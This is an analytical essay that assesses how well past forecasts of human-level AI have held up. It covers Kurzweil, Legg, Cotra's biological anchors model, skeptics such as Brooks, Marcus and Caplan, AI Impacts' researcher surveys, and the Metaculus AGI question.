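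His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, also described the world of 2009 and 2019 in great detail, which gives him a record that others can check. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the material on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine did so, and a second group on a volunteering site rated them separately. In 2020 another set of 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019, with results that appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

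| Predictions for | Graders | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil scores his own predictions much higher, counting 102 of 108 as correct, or 127 of 147 in another version. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp wrote in *Forbes* that most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were wrong. One was that advances in computing would have kept the economy growing, but the economy was in a deep recession that year.

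Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so a wrong picture of future roads got half marks. On the other hand, Kurzweil's mistaken expectations about virtual reality affected many of the 2019 statements, so he lost marks repeatedly for what was arguably a single error. Readers who defended him added that the graders might not know the latest technology, and that a prediction that comes true two years late should not be treated the same as a wrong one.

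The scores also lack a baseline. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, but when readers asked what chance would be, nobody had a good answer. A forecaster can raise a percentage like this by adding safe predictions, and Kurzweil's best-graded prediction for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score either. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself, and the second claim is easier to defend than the first.

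This record is mixed evidence about Kurzweil's 2029 forecast. His predictions were rated clearly worse at twenty years than at ten, and he named 2029 thirty years ahead. But one reader of Armstrong's assessment thought that Kurzweil's predictions about software had held up much better than those about hardware and biology. In the 1980s, Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player in 1998, and he was off by one year, while Simon had been off by thirty. The chess prediction is a single forecast about a skill with a long record of steady improvement, but it is more relevant to 2029 than his predictions about roads and goggles.

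### Shane Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has also stayed close to the same date. He first published his estimate, centered on 2028, before DeepMind had any results, so he can't have based it on what the company's systems could do. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, as Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* reported. "Minimal" suggests a lower bar, so the two estimates may not describe quite the same event. The new forecast can be scored at the end of 2027 if people can agree on whether Minimal AGI has arrived. Legg's penalty, the squared error of his 65% forecast, will be 0.12 if it has and 0.42 if it hasn't.

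The joke that AI is always twenty years away doesn't fit Kurzweil or Legg, because they kept their predicted dates as the years passed. Good moved his later. Keeping the same date shows that a forecaster isn't endlessly postponing the prediction, but a prediction that comes true could still be lucky.

### Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of METR's time horizon looked too low within weeks, had made a far more elaborate forecast in 2020. Her report for Open Philanthropy estimated when someone would first be able to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* says this would probably require a system about as smart as people. Like Moravec, Cotra compared computers with the brain, but she estimated how much computing it would take to *train* such a system, and she treated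 money and better algorithms as separate inputs. Her method has four steps.

1. **Compute needed.** Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train the system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and gave each a weight. One started from the computing done by a human brain. At the extreme, another counted all the computing done by all animals over the course of evolution.
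2. **Compute affordable.** Estimate how many operations the largest training run could use each year, given how much companies would spend and how fast computing was getting cheaper. In 2020 the most advanced model, OpenAI's GPT-3, had used about $10^{23}$.
3. **Algorithmic gain.** Estimate how much more each operation achieves every year as researchers find better methods.
4. **Year of crossing.** Find when the affordable compute, multiplied by the algorithmic gain, reaches the amount needed.

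Let $R$ be the compute needed and $A$ the compute affordable in 2020. If spending grows by a factor $s$ each year, computing per dollar by $p$ and algorithmic efficiency by $g$, the wait is

$$t = \frac{\log(R/A)}{\log(s\,p\,g)}.$$

(Cotra worked with ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers, but the logic is the same.) The median came out at 2053.

In February 2026, Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and found that most of its premises had held up well. Much of the improvement in AI since 2020 had come from more compute. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in giant data centers. Better algorithms had also multiplied the effect of compute, as she assumed. But most current estimates of when AGI will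 arrive run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Alexander judged her date about twenty years too late.

It is too early to score the date itself, but Alexander found that one of the inputs was badly off. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch, an organization that tracks trends in AI, measured the gain at about 200%, so each operation achieved three times as much as the year before. The model also did not account for companies running their training for longer.

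A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the compute needed was a trillion times what anyone could afford in 2020, a round number chosen for the example. *Takeoff speeds update* puts the growth assumed in a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, at about 2.5 times a year for compute and algorithms together. At that rate the gap closes in 30 years, in 2050. If the algorithmic gain alone is changed from 1.3 to 3, growth rises to 5.8 times a year and the gap closes in 2036. With Epoch's figure for total growth, 10.7 times a year, it closes in 2032, so the error in the algorithmic gain accounts for 14 of the 18 years between the first date and the last.

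Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which compared six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same performance, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. Cotra lowered this estimate because, she reasoned, researchers could aim directly at a narrow, well-defined benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. The argument was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching an image model from 2012 was an easy task.

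Davidson's 2023 version added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But it kept a figure for algorithmic progress that was much too low, so the more sophisticated model still gave a late date.

### Was the model sound?

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes Alexander's diagnosis, arguing that the compute needed was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra had no real way to estimate it. Nematodes account for more than 90% of the computing in the evolutionary guess, though the nervous systems of these tiny worms have no obvious bearing on how much computing it takes to train an AI. Alexander had already argued that the highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel, so removing them hardly changes the date. The paper counters that a method that produces such a guess should make one doubt its other guesses too, even if the extreme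 ones cancel.

This goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's report, that people can't get good numbers out of a process they don't understand. Multiplying several rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of two. Some guesses are too high and others too low, so with five of them the combined error is typically only about a factor of five. The method works badly when one guess might be off by a factor of a million. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* concludes that Yudkowsky's forecast was much better than Cotra's. He was right to distrust the date, but unlike Cotra he had not published a probability for each year, so nobody can score the two forecasts by the same rule.

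The objection is also weaker than it seems, because the formula uses a logarithm, so even a large error in the compute needed moves the date by a limited amount. At growth of 10.7 times a year, a millionfold error moves it by about six years. At 2.5 times a year, the same error moves it by 15. The faster the growth, the less it matters exactly how much compute AGI needs, provided that more compute and better algorithms are enough to get there. The model can't establish that they are, and neither could Moravec's.

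A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests a less innocent explanation, that social pressure had more or less settled the answer beforehand. If Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, another input might have shifted to keep the date respectable. The commenter doesn't claim to know which explanation is true, and one forecast isn't enough to tell. Her decision to lower the algorithmic figure is equally consistent with social pressure and ordinary caution.

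Even a model that is right about the causes of progress can miss the date by decades if one growth rate is wrong. But Cotra listed her inputs separately, so other people could find any wrong one long before 2053. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040. Simon's "within ten years" came with no inputs to check, so in 1960 nobody could have said which of his assumptions was failing.

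## Skeptics who said not soon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was Herbert Simon's most persistent critic. In 1965 he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and in 1972 he expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He compared calling the early results progress towards intelligence to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. He thought that people rely mostly on know-how and a sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody can write these down as rules. He therefore expected programs made of explicit rules to do well on tidy problems and then get stuck.

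The programs of the 1960s did get stuck. A critical report in 1966 ended most American funding for machine translation, and another led Britain to cut AI research after 1973. Neural networks, which learn from examples, later did many things that hand-written rules never did, which also fits Dreyfus's diagnosis.

He did worse on specific limits. Dreyfus thought good chess depended on a human player's feel for which part of the board deserves attention, and he made fun of existing chess programs. In 1967 one of them, MIT's Mac Hack, beat him. He replied that he had only described the programs of the time and had never said that no computer could win. That was fair, but it also shows how little a skeptic commits to by saying "can't" without giving a date. Thirty years later Deep Blue won mainly by searching positions very fast, without anything much like that feel. Dreyfus named no years, so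 nobody can score his timing.

### Rodney Brooks's dates

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, published dated predictions about cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them every January 1 until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he settled everything dated before 2030, which accounts for 34 of the 53 dates in his tables.

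Eleven of the 34 are about spaceflight, and five are about what academics, journalists and investors would be saying about AI, which is hard to score. Comparing the wording of the other 18 with the outcomes Brooks reports gives this count:

| Subject | Dates settled | Held | Event came early | Event came late or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Robots | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
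| Language models and conversation | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

All 14 of Brooks's dates for cars and robots are "no earlier than" dates. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before the date, so it holds even if the event never happens. Someone who had answered "not before 2028" to all 14 would have done exactly as well as Brooks. He marked five of them correct before their dates arrived because he saw no chance of the events happening by then. Brooks raised the problem himself in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), where he asked whether he deserved credit for predicting the absence of self-parking garages that nobody was trying to build.

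Brooks's record looks much better next to the industry's forecasts. He collected twenty predictions about self-driving cars by company executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks found that none of those had come true. The executives presumably knew more about their own cars, but he had watched robotics for four decades and had a better idea of how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a service.

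Only one development arrived earlier than Brooks predicted, but it was an important one. He had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo, Google's sister company, was running something that looked and felt like that in San Francisco eight years sooner. He discounts it because remote staff still help the cars. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymos blocked intersections while they waited for people to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Brooks is right that this isn't what companies were promising in 2018. But the cars have no driver in them, and a taxi company that had planned around 2032 would have been unprepared.

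Brooks's record on language models is weaker than his scoring suggests. In 2018 he predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, out of work already published. He counts large language models as a hit. The date was good, but these models are a form of deep learning. In January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT came out, he looked at early versions of them and wrote that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if derivatives of deep learning were all that came. He thought something was going on with language models, but "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine".

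He may have been too hard on himself about the one late item, a conversational agent with long-term context that he expected people to be using by 2025. By then ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, and a more generous judge might have counted the prediction as correct.

### Gary Marcus's predictions and bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is probably the best-known critic of large language models. He publishes predictions every year and offers bets. When Elon Musk said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged him to a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, but Musk never accepted.

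| Claim or bet | Made | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2029, $500,000 offered to Musk | June 2022 | Not accepted; the date is still three years off |
| AI will do fewer than 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | Bet accepted, still open |
| No AGI in 2025 | January 2025 | Right on most definitions |
| No system does more than 4 of those tasks by the end of 2025 | January 2025 | Right by Marcus's own count |
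| Profits from AI models modest or absent in 2025 | January 2025 | Right by Marcus's own count |
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Around the new year of 2026 | Open |

The claims for 2025 come from *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (2025). A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct, or 94%. But someone who predicts "no AGI this year" for twenty years, and is wrong only in the last, would score 95% without ever giving a useful warning. Marcus made other kinds of predictions too, though in several of them he also expected things to stay much as they were. He also gave levels of confidence rather than the probabilities needed to calculate a Brier score.

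The bet on the ten tasks is a better test. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed that a panel of judges would decide. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. The bet is worth it for Brundage only if he is about 91% sure of winning ($20{,}000/22{,}000$), and for Marcus if his chance is a little over 9%. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025.

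A competent adult or a specialist can do seven of the tasks: following a new film, following a new novel, writing accurate obituaries, mastering a new video game within hours, drafting legal briefs without invented cases, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating published proofs into a form that software can check. The other three are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel, all with little or no human help. Brundage needs AI to succeed at eight of the ten, so Marcus wins if the judges reject all three prize-level tasks, even if AI does the other seven perfectly. A reader commented at the time that these three go beyond AGI and that the terms favored Marcus.

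A panel might accept one of the AI discoveries of 2026, but Brundage would still need a prizeworthy book or screenplay unless AI also did all seven of the other tasks. AI is closer to doing the coding task than it was. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years. At 90% reliability, however, it predicted success only on tasks that would take a person hours or days, and the bet asks for code that is *reliably* free of bugs. Video games may be harder. In July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test built on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. Marcus is probably still the favorite, but a win would be stronger evidence that the three prizes are hard to win than that he is right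 about language models.

Some of his other predictions can't be settled. On November 13, 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus said he had been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. Three days later, in *Game over, man?* (2026), he wrote that it pretty much looked like game over for the AI bubble, and that Anthropic would not find it easy to sell its shares that Thursday. The Associated Press reported the sale as the largest initial public offering ever. The shares have swung widely since, so he may yet be right about the bubble, but without an agreed meaning of "bubble", no one can tell. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* avoids this problem by defining a crash by company revenues, with one threshold at $8.5 billion for any quarter of Nvidia's data-center business up to the end of 2026. One bettor put the chance of winning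 on those terms at about one in four, and the other put it at 4%. Nvidia has not come near the threshold.

(Marcus also dismissed a forecast about AI mathematicians by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, before the proofs of 2026.)

### Bryan Caplan's exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, likes to bet on his opinions and had won every public bet that had come due. Around the start of 2023 he gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams, and it got a D. That January he bet Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, that no AI would earn A's on at least five out of six of his exams by January 2029. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, which got an A on the midterm, and Caplan later lost the bet, years before the deadline.

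A single bet is little evidence about Caplan's general judgment. It does illustrate Yudkowsky's warning about judging by present tools, since the D accurately reflected ChatGPT's ability at the time but the speed of improvement mattered more. Caplan also set terms specific enough to make it clear that he had lost, which taught observers more than essays on why machines don't really understand economics.

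Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had earlier made a public offer to bet against people who expected AGI soon, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Their list of tasks included both written tests and physical jobs, such as unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. Someone can reasonably expect AI to pass exams well before it can do household chores, and a single date for "AI" hides that difference.

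### A written case against AGI by 2032

In October 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well below 0.1% in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*. AGI here means a system that matches people in reliability, adapting to new problems, producing new ideas, and how few examples it needs to learn something.

Benchmarks mislead because their makers choose tasks that software can grade and that current models have some hope of solving, unlike most real work. A better test is whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive, and by 2025 it had done little of either. In a METR trial, programmers took 19% longer with an AI assistant. Larger models were bringing smaller gains, and developers would run short of text to train them on. They had no comparable store of data for teaching AI to act on a computer. AGI would therefore need a new method, and seven years is too short to find one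 and turn it into a finished system.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that in 2018 language models were little more than a paper or two, and that anyone describing the systems of 2025 would have sounded absurd. Bouchard answered that this shows only that a lot can happen in seven years. If language models do lead to AGI, seven years has already not been enough, and if they don't, their speed is little evidence of how fast whatever comes next will develop. That answers the analogy well, but it doesn't justify a probability as low as one in a thousand. Nobody knows how long a method that hasn't been found yet would take to develop, and that uncertainty should widen a forecast.

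Some of the evidence also went out of date quickly. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy was calling AI agents "slop" in the same month as Bouchard's post, but had completely changed his mind two months later. Bouchard had pointed out that no model had produced a new scientific idea. By February 2026 even Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, granted that models had correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. They argued, as Bouchard had, that success on particular tasks is not general intelligence. The points about reliability and learning from few examples have held up better. Both are part of Bouchard's definition of AGI, so the forecast may still prove right even if AI takes over most office work.

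Going as low as 0.1% also gains a forecaster almost nothing. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2032, someone who said 10% will have a Brier penalty of 0.01, compared with practically zero for Bouchard. If it has arrived, the penalties will be 0.81 for that person and nearly 1 for Bouchard.

### Capability and effect on different clocks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a more durable position, because it doesn't require AI to stay bad at things. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates four stages that move at different speeds: inventing a method, building products, getting people and firms to use them, and slowly reorganizing work around them. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, just as electricity took decades to transform factories, with the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. They don't think the popularity of chatbots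 contradicts this. In a 2024 survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was helping with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Brooks has reached a similar view from robotics. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to become a solid demonstration, often twenty or more for software to spread, and over fifty for a technology to reshape the economy. Hype moves much faster than any of these. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks called it the "this time is different" mistake. But whether this time is different was the question at issue, and his examples can't settle it because none of those technologies could help install itself.

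Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who know the same facts about AI disagree because they have different pictures of how technology changes over the long run. If so, knowing how the models work gives an AI researcher little advantage in forecasting their effect on the economy, and an economic historian might do as well.

So far events have favored the view that AI's effects will come slowly. At the start of 2025 several technology executives expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes one agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. Agents then improved a great deal, but companies changed more slowly. In Axios' *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* (2026), Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, warns that a jump in AI's capability at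 a task does not instantly automate that task in the economy. Axios adds that coding moved first because the work was already structured in a way that suited AI.

The figures on jobs point the same way, with one exception. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in any of eleven exposed occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025) found in American payroll data that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Total employment kept growing over the period studied, so an average can hide a real effect on people just starting out. As of December 2026 the United States has seen neither mass unemployment nor anything like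 an explosion in output.

Skeptics who forecast slow effects have therefore done clearly better than those who forecast slow capability. Brooks was mostly right about when robots and driverless cars would be in wide use, but wrong in 2022 about how much language models would matter. Caplan was wrong about exams, and Bouchard's argument about agents held up for only a few months. Forecasts of slow effects also have an advantage unrelated to skill, because effects come after capabilities and a prediction that they won't appear stays right for longer. A capability that appeared in 2026 has had hardly any time to change the statistics.

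Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is that the forecasts themselves lack a sound basis. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) lists three things that could support a probability: a record of similar past events, such as insurers have for car accidents; a tested theory of how the event comes about, such as astronomers have for asteroids; or the judgment of a forecaster with a record of success on questions of that kind. They find none of these for human extinction by AI, so a stated "10%" is a feeling expressed as a number. The same reasoning applies, somewhat less strongly, to dates for AGI.

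The objection is serious, and the records of Simon, Good and Cotra don't refute it, but it applies to late dates as well. "Decades" is also a long-range forecast, and it rests on past events, mainly electricity and computers, that may or may not resemble AI. A government that refuses to estimate the chance of AGI by 2032 still has to decide whether to prepare for it, and if it does nothing, it is treating that chance as small. The objection is much weaker for questions a year or two ahead, where forecasters can build up a record.

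The blogger Freddie deBoer objects to prediction altogether. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously only if people can show him the effects now. If he applied this rule strictly, he would recognize any large change only after it had happened. He then offers a three-year bet, which is a much better idea.

Some economists have now attached a date and a test to the claim "not soon", which makes it a forecast. In August 2026 Benjamin Moll, an economist, and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds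 from recessions, and only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. At these odds, each side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. The threshold is so high that Moll and Ho would win even if growth reached 8% a year, which would astonish most economists.

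## Researcher surveys and the Metaculus crowd

Futurists and skeptics choose to publish their forecasts, so they may not be typical of the people who know the field. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, avoids this problem by surveying published AI researchers. It has run the survey four times with nearly identical questions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the results of the latest round, which took place in December 2024, but it came out only in September 2026.

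| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Answers used | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two leading conferences | 352 | About a fifth | 2061 |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | Authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

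HLMI again means machines that do better than people at every task. For the latest round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

With response rates this low, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace points to a bias in the other direction. In 2023, researchers with first degrees from Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

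A bigger gap is that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because they now publish much less at the six venues. Portfolio reports this caveat. Their under-representation probably makes the survey's date later, since company leaders expect far more progress than the median expert on another panel, LEAP, does. The survey therefore mostly shows what well-informed outsiders think. It was also out of date when it appeared. In October 2026, two thirds of the researchers in the small Cybernews poll said AGI already existed or would within five years, according to Playtech. The poll's definition of AGI was much weaker than HLMI, so the two results can't be compared directly.

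### How thousands of answers become one year

No respondent has to name a single date. As Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain, each one gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fit a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ through each person's three points, then average the curves:

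$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t).$$

The published date is the year when $F(t)$ reaches one half. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgment, because someone has to choose the type of curve and how to combine the curves.

The averaging also hides how widely individual answers varied in 2023. Even so, 44% of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about when HLMI would arrive. The combined curve was wide too, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

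### Tasks or occupations

The date depends heavily on how AI Impacts words the question. It asks some respondents, chosen at random, when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, instead of every *task*. In the latest survey their 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and over a century in 2022.

This makes little sense if both groups understood the questions as written. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both groups were also told to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

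Grace and her colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may think about adoption despite the instruction. The occupation question also comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. (In 2023, the most common type of job that people named as among the last to go was computer and mathematical work.)

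A smaller change in wording also matters. AI Impacts gives half the respondents fixed probabilities and asks for years, and gives the other half fixed years and asks for probabilities. In 2023 the first group's answers put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight to produce the well-known 2047 estimate.

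Differences like this are called framing effects. They suggest that many respondents have no settled forecast and work one out on the spot. The changes between surveys are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the mix of wordings the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

### The milestones that have come due

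HLMI has not clearly arrived, so nobody can score those dates yet. But AI Impacts also asks about dozens of narrower tasks, and some of the dates forecast for those have passed. The first five rows below use dates from the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the last two use dates from the 2023 survey.

| Task | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | On time: a program beat top professionals in 2019 |
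| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Late: robots were still much slower then |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | About 2024 | Early, by about three years |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Early, by about three years |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 | Early |
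| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | By 2028 | Early |

The researchers' forecasts were reasonably accurate on average, but they expected progress in writing and programming too late and progress in robotics too early. These errors partly cancel in an average, which may be why people disagree so much about the surveys' record. Jimmys Post's *There’s a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* reports that Grace and her colleagues thought the 2016 survey had done a "fairly good job" on milestones, while the philosopher Émile Torres said that many AI experts don't have a good track record. The researchers' worst miss so far is in mathematics, where they predicted in 2023 that a famous open problem would take 27 years to solve.

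The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence than they look. A task forecast for 2028 may already have been achieved early, but it can't yet be late, so counting such tasks now will make the researchers look too cautious.

The definition of success is also loose. AI Impacts calls a task feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" should it choose to, so a task can count as feasible even if nobody has done it. In 2016 researchers expected AI to beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II at least half the time by about 2022. DeepMind's program reached the game's top league in 2019, but DeepMind moved on without showing that it could beat the very best players. Whether another year's work would have been enough is a matter of opinion.

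The task dates also changed much less than the HLMI date. Between 2022 and 2023 the average date for the 32 repeated tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Over the same period the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier (AI Impacts had by then recalculated the 2022 figure as 2060), and the date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Researchers already expected most of the tasks within a decade, which left less room for a large change. Still, they hadn't changed their minds much about what AI would do next, but they expected HLMI and full automation much sooner, perhaps because ChatGPT made those easier to imagine.

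### The Metaculus question

Metaculus users can update their forecasts at any time and see what the rest of the crowd thinks. In 2021, their median date for the first "general AI system" was about 2049. It moved to about 2037 in 2022 and about 2033 in 2023. The crowd reacted sooner than the researchers did, moving its date by about twelve years around 2022, while the researchers surveyed that summer had moved theirs by only two years since 2016.

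After the steep fall, the forecast date on the Metaculus question page moved both earlier and later. The first three readings below are undated, but their order can be inferred from the number of forecasters.

| Reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1,421 forecasters | November 2031 | June 2027 to April 2042 |
| 1,499 forecasters | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
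| 1,741 forecasters | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| About the end of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |

By mid-March 2026 the median was September 2032, according to a copy of the question page kept by Longterm Wiki.

To settle the question, one unified system has to meet four conditions:

1. It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which it can exchange text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it.
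2. It can control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from ordinary instructions.
3. It scores at least 75% in every subject of a broad set of exam questions, and 90% on average.
4. It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same rules for a prediction market. The rules are far more precise than "human-level AI", but writing them meant guessing which tests would still be hard when AGI was near. Exam questions and short programming problems turned out to be among the easier parts, so the date now depends largely on the robot and on somebody organizing a serious Turing test.

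The rules could also be too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid system, unable to develop really new abilities, might still pass. That market put the chance that the winning system would fall short of AGI at 76%, but it had only seven traders, so the estimate is weak evidence. The concern is reasonable, because a company could train a system specifically for these four tests.

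### Why a forecast should not drift

The researchers' forecast date has moved earlier in every survey. If that movement was predictable, the researchers were mistaken not to account for it sooner, even though the revisions may look like sensible learning from events.

Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. Next year's AI models may be impressive, which would raise the forecast to 30%, or disappointing, which would lower it to 10%. If the two are equally likely, the average of next year's forecasts is 20%, the same as today's. Now suppose the forecaster expects to be at 30% next year whatever happens. Then the evidence they already have supports 30%, and they should say so today. In general, if $p_t$ is the probability of a fixed event given everything known at time $t$, then

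$$p_t = E[\,p_{t+1}\mid \text{everything known at } t\,].$$

The forecast will change, often by a lot, but nobody should be able to say in advance which way it will go on average.

Each year that passes without HLMI rules out the earliest possible dates, so a forecaster who learns nothing else should move their median date slightly later. A researcher whose median was 2061 in 2016, and who had learned by 2024 only that HLMI had not arrived, should then have given a date a little after 2061.

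In the surveys, the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight of those years were time passing, and the other 19 came from people changing their minds. When Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, six of those eight years had already passed, and the forecast date had moved only two years earlier.

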